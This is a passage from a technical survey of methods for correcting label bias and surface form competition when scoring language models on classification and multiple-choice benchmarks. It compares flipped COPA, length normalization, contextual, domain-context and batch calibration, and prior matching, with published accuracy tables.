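COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, allows a more direct test of surface form competition. Each question has a statement and two possible causes or effects. In one question, the statement is "the bar closed" and the possible causes are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". Holtzman and colleagues reversed the order and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is then the same for both options, so neither its prior probability nor its synonyms can favour one option.

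In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, although the meaning is practically the same. In the flipped version, the score was about −12 with either wording.

| GPT-3 size | COPA, raw | COPA, corrected | Flipped COPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7B | 68.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| 6.7B | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| 13B | 79.2% | 84.2% | 79.0% |
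| 175B | 85.2% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

Raw, averaged and corrected scores all give the same accuracy on the flipped version because the methods differ only when the scored strings differ, and here the strings are identical. The matching accuracies are therefore not evidence for any theory.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw scoring does worse than their correction. Their figures support this only weakly. If competition were holding down the raw scores, flipping should raise them, but it changed the scores of the four GPT-3 models by between −1.6 and +1.0 points. Over all eight models, including GPT-2, the average gain was 0.7 points. Flipping also makes some sentences less natural, which might cancel out a real gain. COPA is also unlikely to show a large effect, because its priors don't favor the wrong answers.

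### Answer length

Each extra token lowers a string's summed log-probability, so raw scores favour short options. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but favours predictable phrases. Suppose a model gives the label "Sports" a probability of 0.10. For "Business & Finance", it gives 0.05 to the first token, 0.90 to "&" and 0.95 to "Finance". The product is 0.043, so "Sports" wins on the sum. The geometric mean, which corresponds to the average log-probability, is 0.35, so "Business & Finance" wins on the average. Only the first token of the longer label is informative, because the other two just complete a familiar phrase.

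*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows this bias in Llama 3.1 8B on Yahoo questions sorted by topic. Without examples, the model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often when labels were scored by the sum of their token log-probabilities, and "Business & Finance" too often when they were scored by the average. On AG News, averaging lowered zero-shot macro-F1 from 58.5% to 17.7%.

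Length still accounts for a large part of the problem on OpenBookQA. For the smallest GPT-3 model, averaging raised accuracy from 17.2% to 27.2%, a gain of 10 points compared with 25.6 for the full correction. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging works partly because length is a rough stand-in for the prior. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, so a string with twice as many tokens should have roughly twice the negative log-prior.

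Subtracting the prior without adjusting for length can overcorrect and favor long labels. The corrected score is still a sum over tokens, so small changes accumulate. If the input makes each token of a 60-token label 10% more probable, the label's total probability rises by a factor of about 300. This probably explains why contextual calibration gave nearly constant answers on AG News and DBpedia.

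Normalized contextual calibration divides by length first. It takes the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities, does the same with a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the text, and divides the first by the second. For a label with n tokens and a single meaningless input, the logarithm of the result is

score(y) = (1/n) × [log P(y | x) − log P(y | "N/A")]

This is the same kind of difference as in the PMI correction, averaged per token. The published version averages the baseline over five meaningless inputs.

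In a deliberately absurd example, a prompt asks for the sentiment of a sentence saying that a product has completely changed the writer's life for the better. The options are five ordinary labels and the long opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Llama 3.1 8B's raw probabilities are highest for "positive" (0.86). Averaging ranks the Dickens passage first (0.41), as does contextual calibration (0.99). Normalized contextual calibration ranks the correct label, "very positive", first (0.81).

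On OpenBookQA, the newer models also get low macro-F1 scores when using raw probabilities. The prompts include five worked examples but don't list the options for each question. A uniform guesser would get about 25%.

| Model | Raw | Averaged | Contextual calibration | Normalized contextual calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.3% | 26.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.2% | 33.7% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
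| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.7% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 32.8% | 33.2% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.1% | 37.4% | 36.5% | 44.4% |

The normalized method is best for three of the five models. It beats plain contextual calibration by much more on two other question sets, where the plain version often lowers accuracy sharply. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.7% with raw probabilities, 34.7% with contextual calibration and 58.4% with the normalized version. In text classification, the normalized version can also do worse than raw probabilities when the prompt's examples already cover every label. On AG News with five examples, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 83.8% to 78.0%.

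### Counting other wordings

A more literal remedy for competition is to credit each label with the probability that goes to its synonyms. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, do this with a method they call Semantic Softmax. It takes the 50 most probable next tokens and weights each one by its similarity to the label, using the model's own output embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens in its last layer):

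score(label) = Σ P(token | x) × max(0, similarity(token, label) − 0.8)

The scores are then rescaled to add up to one. The label's own token has a similarity of 1 and a weight of 0.2, a synonym with a similarity of 0.9 has half that weight, and any token with a similarity of 0.8 or less has a weight of zero.

The tests used Qwen-3 1.7B and Phi-4-mini on Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels and on comments rated for toxicity. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, macro-F1 rose by 1.7 to 3.9 points and AUROC rose by 0.012 to 0.098. A constant offset can't change AUROC, so the synonyms must have carried some information about the text.

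This is limited evidence about surface form competition. Badhe and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary label probabilities, so it isn't clear how much of the macro-F1 gain a simple bias correction would have produced. Embeddings often place opposites close together, so the method could count votes for a label's antonym toward that label. It also works only on single tokens, so it wouldn't help with an answer like "Whirlpool bath", and it has not been tested on multiple-choice questions.

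For full-length options, Janeiro and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 4.6 write up to five paraphrases of each option, then scored the option by its most probable wording. To test this method, ParaEval, they trained pairs of models on the same material in different words. In one pair of 1-billion-parameter models, the first learned from English web text and the second from the same text translated into Spanish and back. Standard scoring put the first model 2.3 points ahead on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points ahead on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, it was 0.1 points ahead on ARC-Easy and 1.3 points behind on HellaSwag. The two models had seen the same facts, so the original gaps were probably mostly due to wording.

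Wording can also have a large effect on a single model's score. Paraphrasing only the right answers raised accuracy on ARC by about 8 to 14 points, and paraphrasing only the wrong ones lowered it by 12 to 13. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the best of six wordings can never score lower than the original, which favors whichever side is paraphrased. Paraphrasing every option hardly raised accuracy. For the English models, it went from 72.3% to 70.5% on ARC-Easy at 1 billion parameters, and from 54.4% to 56.7% on ARC-Challenge at 8 billion. If competition between wordings were regularly hiding right answers on these tests, paraphrasing every option should have helped more. The paper doesn't report results for OpenBookQA, where the problem is worst.

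### Does competition explain the gains?

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to put an upper limit on the effect of competition. The probability that synonyms take from the listed options can't be larger than the total probability outside those options. Competition therefore can't change the answer if

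1 − (total probability of the options) < P(top option) − P(second option)

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 55% of the probability and "puddle" has 35%, "puddle" would still come second even if the remaining 10% all belonged to its synonyms.

When the prompt contained only the question, as in the GPT-3 experiments on OpenBookQA, the listed options got very little of the probability. The condition that rules out an effect from competition held for at most 3% of the questions for each of the six models. Competition could therefore have affected nearly all the questions, but this doesn't show that it did.

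GPT-3 curie, a base model with about 6.7 billion parameters, was given prompts that listed the options with letters and asked for the letter. With eight worked examples in this format, it put 99.6% of its probability on the listed letters. Competition could have affected at most 8.3% of its answers on OpenBookQA, but the PMI correction still raised accuracy from 26.8% to 42.7%. At least 7 of those 16 points must have come from something else, most likely from removing a preference for certain letters. The correction can evidently work without any competition to remove, so its success on other formats doesn't prove that competition caused the errors there.

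Putting more probability on the answer options did not reliably improve accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, using prompts with one worked example. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the probability on those options rose from 2.5% to 97.9% for OPT 30B, a base model, but its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 27.3%. For the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, a similar increase in probability came with a rise in accuracy from 34.2% to 54.3%.

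The correction raised every model's accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but it generally hurt the strongest models when the prompt did. With no examples and only the question in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, from 42.8% to 63.0% on OpenBookQA. With lettered options, the correction barely changed the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA (80.0% before, 80.4% after) and lowered it from 63.8% to 54.0% on MMLU. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend the correction for base models when the prompt contains only the question, and a lettered list without correction for instruction-tuned models.

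These models date from 2022 or earlier, but the choice of format still matters. An evaluator who scores each option's text has to account for a separate prior for every string. With lettered options, the possible answers are the same few letters on every question, so any remaining bias is again a preference among fixed labels.

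## How does calibration with meaningless inputs estimate the bias?

When every input has the same label words, one estimate of the offset can be used for the whole test set. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which estimates the offset without labelled data. The evaluator replaces the text to be classified with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probability the model gives each label word. A model without label bias should give each label the same probability for this input, so the method treats any difference as bias.

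### The procedure

1. Keep the prompt as it is, including any worked examples, but put a content-free input in place of the text. Zhao and colleagues use "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string in turn.
2. Record the probabilities of the label words for each of these inputs, rescaled to add up to one.
3. Average the three results for each label.
4. For each real input, divide each label's probability by that label's average.
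5. Choose the label with the largest result.

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with two labeled examples, a negative review followed by a positive one. With "N/A" as the third review, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. Suppose a real review in its place gets 55% and 45%. The uncalibrated answer is "Positive", but dividing each probability by its "N/A" value gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the calibrated answer is "Negative".

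Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms. With a single content-free input, the correction is therefore

corrected gap(x) = gap(x) − gap("N/A")

Here gap("N/A") is log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48. Subtracting it lowers the review's gap from 0.20 to −0.28, which changes the prediction to "Negative". The lukewarm review from earlier would still be "Positive", since its gap would fall from 0.69 to 0.21. The correction is equivalent to raising the threshold on the rescaled probability of "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.618.

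Each gap is the sum of the evidence from the input and an offset. Subtracting the gap for "N/A" from the gap for x leaves exactly the evidence from x if "N/A" contains no evidence for either label and has the same offset as real inputs. Most of the method's failures happen because one of these two assumptions is false.

Another way to use the same reading is to subtract the probabilities themselves. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2023) tried this in *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential*. With two labels, it makes no difference to the decision, because both rules put the threshold at the placeholder's own probability, and the two versions had identical scores on all seven of their two-class datasets. With more labels, the rules can disagree, as in this made-up example for a news article:

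| Label | Placeholder | Article | Divided | Subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.50 | +0.03 |
| Sports | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | +0.15 |
| Business | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.79 | −0.08 |
| Technology | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

Division picks "World" and subtraction picks "Sports". Dividing by a very small probability can greatly inflate a label's score, so a small error in the probability measured with the placeholder input can have a large effect for a rare label. This may be why, in a test by Nie and colleagues on Yahoo questions with ten topics, division cut the accuracy of RoBERTa, an older model that fills in blanks, from 32.4% to 15.2%, while subtraction cut it to 26.9%. Division was better for BERT, a similar model, on AG News, where it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%, compared with 67.9% for subtraction.

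### Gains on GPT-3 and GPT-2

The original results come from now-obsolete models, but they show why the method became a standard baseline. The table shows zero-shot accuracy before and after calibration. TREC is a set of questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer they need.

| Test set | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 44.0% → 60.0% | 44.7% → 63.2% | 43.9% → 73.9% |
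| DBpedia | 64.3% → 58.3% | 36.0% → 38.7% | 22.0% → 59.7% |
| TREC | 24.0% → 37.3% | 31.0% → 38.8% | 47.4% → 57.4% |
| SST-2 | 60.0% → 82.0% | 57.2% → 71.4% | 71.6% → 75.8% |

On AG News, the largest GPT-3 was no better than GPT-2 before calibration and 14 points better after it, because label bias had hidden the difference. Zhao and colleagues also compared the method with the best possible correction of this type, which they found by searching over weights on labelled validation data. On AG News with the largest GPT-3, contextual calibration came close to this upper limit.

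The method did not always help. It lowered GPT-2's score on DBpedia by six points and its accuracy on CommitmentBank from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below uniform chance. Correcting for label bias can therefore produce below-chance accuracy as well as fix it.

### The choice of placeholder

Zhao and colleagues tried several content-free inputs on SST-2 with one worked example in the prompt and on AG News with none. Accuracy without calibration was 66.5% on SST-2 and 48.5% on AG News. The table shows how many percentage points each input added.

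| Content-free input | Gain on SST-2 | Gain on AG News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "N/A" | +7.7 | +16.0 |
| "[MASK]" | +8.0 | +15.3 |
| Empty string | +6.4 | +16.2 |
| Average of these three | +12.5 | +18.0 |
| "the" | +2.6 | +10.5 |
| "abc" | +11.0 | +8.8 |
| "the man." | +12.9 | +13.5 |
| Random keystrokes (two versions) | +12.8, +11.9 | +16.0, +17.0 |

Every placeholder was better than no calibration, but the choice of placeholder changed accuracy by up to about ten points. Zhao and colleagues picked the average of three because it did best on AG News, so its accuracy there is slightly overstated. This problem doesn't affect the results on the other datasets, where they used the same average.

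In tests by Nie and colleagues, accuracy after calibration depended heavily on the placeholder used for the missing review. They tested BERT on Amazon product reviews, half positive and half negative, with "good" and "bad" as the label words. Given only a mask token, which marks the blank to fill in, BERT gave "good" a probability of 92%, but the best threshold for the real reviews was 96%. On the log-odds scale, the estimated bias was 2.4, while the best value was about 3.2. Calibrating with this estimate raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.7%. Nie and colleagues also tested the PMI correction, which for fixed labels is the same division with a different placeholder. They used the usual prompt template with an empty review, and accuracy rose to 70.8%.

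Across all 11 datasets, the mask token and the empty template worked about equally well as placeholders for BERT. For RoBERTa, the average score was 41.3% without correction, 40.0% with the mask token and 43.4% with the empty template.

Fei and colleagues found direct evidence that "N/A" is not neutral. On three sentiment datasets, calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" shifted its predictions slightly towards the positive class, and repeating "N/A" more times increased the shift. "N/A" must therefore have made the model seem more biased towards the negative class than it was on real reviews, so dividing by the estimated bias overcorrected. The same number of random English words did not have this effect, and replacing "N/A" with even one random English word improved GPT-J's overall performance.

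The placeholder's length also affects calibration, which improved as Fei and colleagues used more random words, up to the average length of the real inputs. When they tested the longest and shortest 10% of texts separately, long placeholders worked better for the long texts and short placeholders for the short ones. This suggests that the offset changes with input length, so a three-character placeholder is a poor match for a news article.

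### Words from the dataset

A placeholder like "N/A" contains nothing about the subject, so it can't be used to detect domain-label bias. Fei and colleagues found an example of this bias when they gave GPT-J random words from a set of tweets, and the model leaned strongly towards "hate".

Their remedy, domain-context calibration, builds the meaningless input from the dataset itself. The evaluator pools all the words of the unlabelled texts, draws as many words at random as an average text contains, and puts them into the prompt as if they were an input. Repeating this 20 times gives 20 sets of label probabilities, and the score for a real input is

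score(label) = p(label | x) / average of p(label | random text) over the 20 random texts

Random texts of this kind have the vocabulary and length of real inputs, but their word order makes no sense and they mix words from all classes. In tests on four datasets, 20 random texts were enough for a stable estimate of the bias, and so was a pool of words from 50 unlabelled inputs.

Fei and colleagues compared the average macro-F1 of the two methods on three tweet datasets, for hate speech, irony and offensive language, all with a large domain-label bias.

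| Model | Worked examples | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0% | 30.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8% | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3 175B | 0 | 51.5% | 36.2% | 61.4% |
| GPT-3 175B | 8 | 47.4% | 49.8% | 61.8% |

Without examples, contextual calibration cut GPT-J's score from 56.0% to 30.9%, about what a constant answer would get on two roughly balanced classes. This could happen if the estimated bias is in the wrong direction. If the model favours "neutral" on "N/A" but "hate" on real tweets, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities makes it lean further towards "hate". In the earlier worked example, a model with an offset of 1 has an accuracy of 73.9%. If the placeholder gives a wrong estimate of −2, subtracting it raises the offset to 3 and accuracy falls to 51.1%. Fei and colleagues don't report the "N/A" probabilities for these tweets,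 so this explanation is a guess.

The damage was much smaller with eight worked examples in the prompt. Examples probably make the model treat "N/A" more like another tweet, and they add a bias of their own that calibration with the placeholder does measure. Most of the evidence for contextual calibration comes from prompts with examples, so it may not apply to zero-shot classification.

The full comparison covers 24 datasets, with eight worked examples in every prompt. Averaging the published macro-F1 scores for GPT-J by type of task gives:

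| Type of task | Datasets | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment and topic | 10 | 64.0% | 67.5% | 72.2% |
| Inference between sentences | 4 | 31.8% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Detection (hate speech, irony, stance) | 10 | 40.6% | 38.8% | 52.4% |
| All | 24 | 48.9% | 50.1% | 59.1% |

Contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score on 12 of the 24 datasets, although some of the losses were tiny. Domain-context calibration raised it on 23 and left it unchanged on the other. GPT-3, tested on only 12 of the datasets, averaged 56.7% without calibration, 58.6% with contextual calibration and 64.3% with domain-context calibration.

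Domain-context calibration also did better when the model was given no examples. For RoBERTa-large, the average over the same 24 datasets was 37.5% without calibration, 38.1% with contextual calibration and 48.8% with domain-context calibration.

Random words from the dataset carry more meaning than "N/A", which is a risk when one class is much more common than the other. If 95% of the tweets in a dataset were hateful, a random sample of their words would look hateful too. The method would subtract this as bias, and the model would then answer "neutral" too often. Most of the 24 datasets have unequal classes and the method still did well on them, so moderate imbalance seems manageable. The method also needs a collection of unlabelled inputs from the task, whereas "N/A" can be used with only one input.

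### Changing the weights instead

Both of these methods correct the model's output without changing the model. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) instead use meaningless inputs to train the model briefly, until it gives each label about the same probability when there is nothing to classify.

He et al. used GPT-4 to write a large set of inputs that carry no information, ranging from "This is an example sentence." to strings of symbols. They kept the 800 that fitted best with the rest of the prompt, according to a model that predicts whether one sentence would plausibly follow another. This removed most of the random symbols. They then turned each input into a prompt such as "An empty sentence. It is about" followed by a blank.

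Training minimises the distance between the model's label probabilities and equal probabilities. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for k labels is

KL = Σ (1/k) × log[(1/k) / p(label)]

The divergence is zero when all labels are equally probable. It is 0.03 for the 61.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured and 0.83 for a 95/5 split, so strong preferences have the most influence on training. The loss is the average divergence of the individual prompts plus the divergence of their average prediction.

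Training changes only the network's bias parameters, about 0.1% of the total. These are the constants that each layer adds to its output, and they are unrelated to label bias. Too much training would make the model give all labels equal probability on every input, including real ones, so He and colleagues stop after one batch of 32 prompts.

They compared this with dividing the output probabilities, using RoBERTa-large without examples on eight datasets. They measured accuracy on five of the datasets and weighted F1 on the other three.

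| Test set | No calibration | Output divided | Weights updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 47.0% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| DBpedia | 58.2% | 54.1% | 61.8% |
| TREC | 24.0% | 29.4% | 31.1% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 50.8% | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| SST-5 | 31.5% | 33.0% | 37.5% |
| Laptop reviews | 54.6% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 68.6% | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| Twitter sentiment | 19.7% | 43.4% | 51.7% |
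| Average | 44.3% | 51.1% | 54.0% |

Most of the gain came from correcting the output, and more than two-thirds of the additional 2.9 points came from DBpedia and Twitter. He and colleagues also chose the stopping rule and the learning rate after looking at test-set accuracy, so the advantage may be smaller on new data. Updating all the weights did worse, averaging 51.9%, probably because it damaged other things the model had learned. Changing only the bias parameters lowered performance on the other tasks by no more than 2% and barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

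A weight update can do more than add a constant to each label's score, so in principle it can improve the ranking of the inputs as well as the threshold. He and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations of subjective and objective sentences, and the two groups were easier to tell apart after the update. But dividing the output did just as well on that dataset, so a better ranking doesn't seem to have mattered much. Weight updates have a clearer advantage when the model is later fine-tuned on 16 labelled examples per class. Fine-tuning alone averaged 77.1% accuracy. Starting from the updated weights raised this to 79.3%, while dividing the output after fine-tuning lowered it to 74.8%.

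The method needs access to the weights and must be repeated for each set of label words. The main results are for a model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Tests on newer models

Most tests on newer models use prompts with worked examples, and their results are mixed. Bhatt and Ivanova applied contextual calibration to Llama 3.1 8B with two examples in the prompt. On six datasets of yes/no and entailment questions, it raised the base model's accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points. The instruction-tuned version had less bias to remove, and its accuracy changed by −0.1 to +4.4 points. Calibration lowered accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions.

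Even where contextual calibration helped, it often removed only part of the bias. On bAbI, the base model gave the same answer 91% of the time. Contextual calibration lowered this to about 79% and raised accuracy from 59.0% to 70.8%, while Bhatt and Ivanova's own correction reached 87.9% accuracy.

Guo and Yuan measured this shortfall in 45 cases where a model gave mostly one answer to two-class prompts with eight examples. Contextual calibration balanced the answers in only 16 of them. Random words from the dataset also balanced 16, as did null prompts of the kind He and colleagues use, although Guo and Yuan only subtracted the bias measured with these prompts and did not update the model's weights. The advantage that words from the dataset had in earlier tests did not appear here. Guo and Yuan mostly used film reviews and unrelated label words like "circle" and "square", so subject matter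 should be a small part of the offset.

The content-free inputs pointed in the right direction every time but usually showed too small an offset. For the 38 most extreme cases, Guo and Yuan divided the offset that the placeholders showed by the average gap on the real queries:

| Share of the offset that the placeholders showed | Cases | Balanced after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.55 | 18 | 0 |
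| 0.55 to 0.8 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.8 or more | 5 | 4 |

With "circle" and "square" as labels, the offset measured with placeholders was 95% of Llama 3's full offset, and calibration reduced its "circle" answers from 100% to 49%. For Qwen3.5, the measured offset was 80% of the full offset, and the model still answered "circle" every time after calibration.

Whether a partial correction helps accuracy depends on how strong the signal is. In the worked example, accuracy is 51.1% with an offset of 3. Removing half of the offset raises accuracy to 65.1%, and removing 80% raises it to 80.0%, close to the maximum of 84.1%. Guo and Yuan's models often had offsets much larger than their signal, and in that case even the fifth that remains after an 80% correction can be enough to decide every answer.

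Contextual calibration did worse on four-class prompts. Guo and Yuan found 894 cases on AG News in which a model's scores produced mostly one answer, and contextual calibration balanced 49 of them (5.5%). With four labels, calibration has to estimate three separate gaps between labels correctly from the placeholder inputs.

When labels have several tokens, contextual calibration also overcorrects in favour of long ones. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, it lowered the average macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B over eight datasets from 54.2% to 15.4%, with five examples in the prompt. The version that adjusts for length reached 63.5%. Its largest gains were on datasets with many long labels. On Banking77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 categories, the score rose from 37.8% to 59.5%.

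There is less evidence on newer models given no examples. When Patel and colleagues tested contextual calibration on computer logs, its effect depended on the prompt. With no examples, calibration reduced the number of combinations with very lopsided answers from five of eight to three. When the prompt already contained similar past excerpts with their correct labels, calibration increased the number from zero of eight to two. The total across all prompts hardly changed.

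## How does calibration on the test questions work, and what does it assume?

Placeholders such as "N/A" often show only part of a model's offset, because they differ from real inputs in length, subject and form. An evaluator can instead estimate the offset from the model's scores on the real inputs, without looking at their labels. The log-odds gap for each input is its evidence plus the offset, so

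average gap = average evidence + offset

If half of the inputs are positive and half negative, and the evidence is about equally strong in both directions, the average evidence is close to zero, so the average gap is a good estimate of the offset.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where calibrating with a placeholder sharply lowers accuracy. In the QNLI dataset, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The placeholder prompt uses "N/A" for both, and the models tested favoured "yes", probably because the two strings are identical. Contextual calibration treated this preference as label bias and corrected for it, which lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model from 2023, from 81.2% to 56.9% with one worked example per class in the prompt. Correcting with the average score on the real questions gave 82.5%.

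### Four ways to read the offset

The simplest rule is the balanced threshold of Burns and colleagues, which sets γ to the median gap so that the model gives each of two answers for half of the inputs.

Batch calibration, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the mean instead of the median. For M unlabelled inputs x₁ to x_M, the score of a label is

score(y) = log p(y | x) − (1/M) × Σ log p(y | xᵢ)

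With two labels, this puts the threshold at the mean gap. The formula stays the same for any number of labels.

Prior matching, a method from Liusie and colleagues, multiplies each label's probability by a weight and rescales the results to add up to one. It searches for the weights that make each label's average probability over the unlabelled inputs equal its assumed share of the test set. By default, all classes get the same share.

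Like batch calibration, Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, subtracts an average log-probability, but it computes the average over about 100 held-out questions with known answers. They pick these questions so that each answer is correct equally often.

The first three rules can disagree on a small batch. Suppose that a model's gaps for six reviews are 5.0, 1.6, 1.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1:

| Rule | Threshold | "Positive" answers |
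| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncalibrated | 0 | 6 |
| Balanced threshold | anywhere between 0.6 and 1.3 | 3 |
| Prior matching | 1.21 | 3 |
| Batch calibration | 1.50 | 2 |

One very clear review raises the mean, so batch calibration rejects the review with a gap of 1.3. Prior matching is less sensitive to such reviews because a probability can't exceed one. On a large balanced test set with symmetric evidence, the three thresholds are nearly the same.

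Labels would add little to these estimates if the class shares are already known. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, compared unlabelled correction with logistic regression, the standard supervised way to fit a constant for each label. If the regression can only add constants, its best fit makes the average corrected probability of each label equal that label's share of the data. Prior matching imposes the same condition, so an evaluator who knows the shares can find the same constants from unlabelled inputs. Estienne and colleagues confirmed this with an iterative algorithm, which gave identical results to the regression. However, logistic regression optimises the quality of the probabilities, and the constants that do this do not always give the highest accuracy.

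None of the rules needs many inputs. Zhou and colleagues got good results with about 10 unlabelled examples, and Bhatt and Ivanova gained little from more than 100 labelled ones. The earlier example, with a signal of +1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation 1, shows why. The gaps in a balanced population have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the mean of 10 gaps has a standard error of about 0.45. A threshold off by that much lowers accuracy only from 84.1% to 81.8%.

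### A stronger baseline for an unsupervised probe

Burns and colleagues used the balanced threshold to build a baseline for their own method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which tries to find the right answer in a model's internal activations even when the model's output doesn't give it. The method presents each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then trains a probe on the activations, without labels, to give the two versions confident and opposite probabilities of being true.

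The experiments covered six models on ten datasets, each balanced and cut to at most 1,000 examples, with about nine prompts per dataset. The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Uncalibrated | Balanced threshold | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% |
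| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| Average | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

The probe is 8.4 points ahead of the uncalibrated scores but only 4.0 points ahead of the calibrated ones. Adjusting the threshold, which doesn't require looking inside the model, therefore removes slightly more than half of the probe's lead. Burns and colleagues report the smaller figure as their main result. Most of that 4.0-point lead comes from T5, where the probe is ahead by 12.7 points. For the other four models, its average lead is 1.9 points, and for RoBERTa it is behind.

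Uncalibrated accuracy is a weak baseline here because the probe has its own bias correction. Before training it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and do the same for "No". For a linear readout of the activations, this removes any offset that all the questions share. A baseline is weak in the same way whenever the new method uses unlabelled test inputs and the baseline doesn't.

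The evaluation also slightly favours the probe. The training objective doesn't determine which side of the probe means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. The probe therefore can't score below 50%, and a useless one would average about 52% on 400 independent questions.

However, moving the threshold can't fully explain the probe's accuracy. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy with the balanced threshold fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers must therefore have changed more than an offset shared by all the questions.

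### How much accuracy do the rules recover?

Liusie and colleagues tested prior matching on FlanT5-large with many combinations of prompts and label words. They compared it with dividing each label's probability by its probability for an empty input, and with the best weights a search could find using the correct labels. The table shows average accuracy over the combinations. SNLI and MNLI are three-class entailment tests, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing.

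| Test set | Uncalibrated | Empty input | Prior matching | Best weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb reviews | 85.4% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 78.8% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 86.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| SNLI | 45.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| MNLI | 43.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| QQP | 65.4% | 77.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |

Prior matching came within about a point of the best weights on every set except QQP. It also made the choice of wording matter much less. On Rotten Tomatoes, the standard deviation across combinations fell from 14.0 to 1.6 points. FlanT5's training included similar tasks, so the model probably had an unusually strong signal to recover.

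Batch calibration helped much more when the prompt contained examples. With one example per class, it raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy over 13 datasets from 66.2% to 74.4%. Without examples, it raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 59.4%. The zero-shot effect of batch calibration varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on RTE and by 5.8 to 10.2 points on three sets of deliberately difficult entailment questions, but fell on several other sets.

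Bhatt and Ivanova compared contextual calibration, batch calibration and RBCorr on the same scores. The table shows their results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with two worked examples in the prompt. The last row averages the results for four groups of subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark.

| Test set | Uncalibrated | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
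| Arithmetic | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| bAbI | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| COMPS | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| EWoK | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| SNLI | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MNLI | 49.2% | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU | 60.7% | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

On MMLU, the model had little bias to remove, and contextual calibration increased it. In the social science subjects, the model's answers were 4 percentage points away from an even split over A, B, C and D. After contextual calibration they were 39 points away, and accuracy dropped by 14 points. The two methods that use real questions left accuracy almost unchanged.

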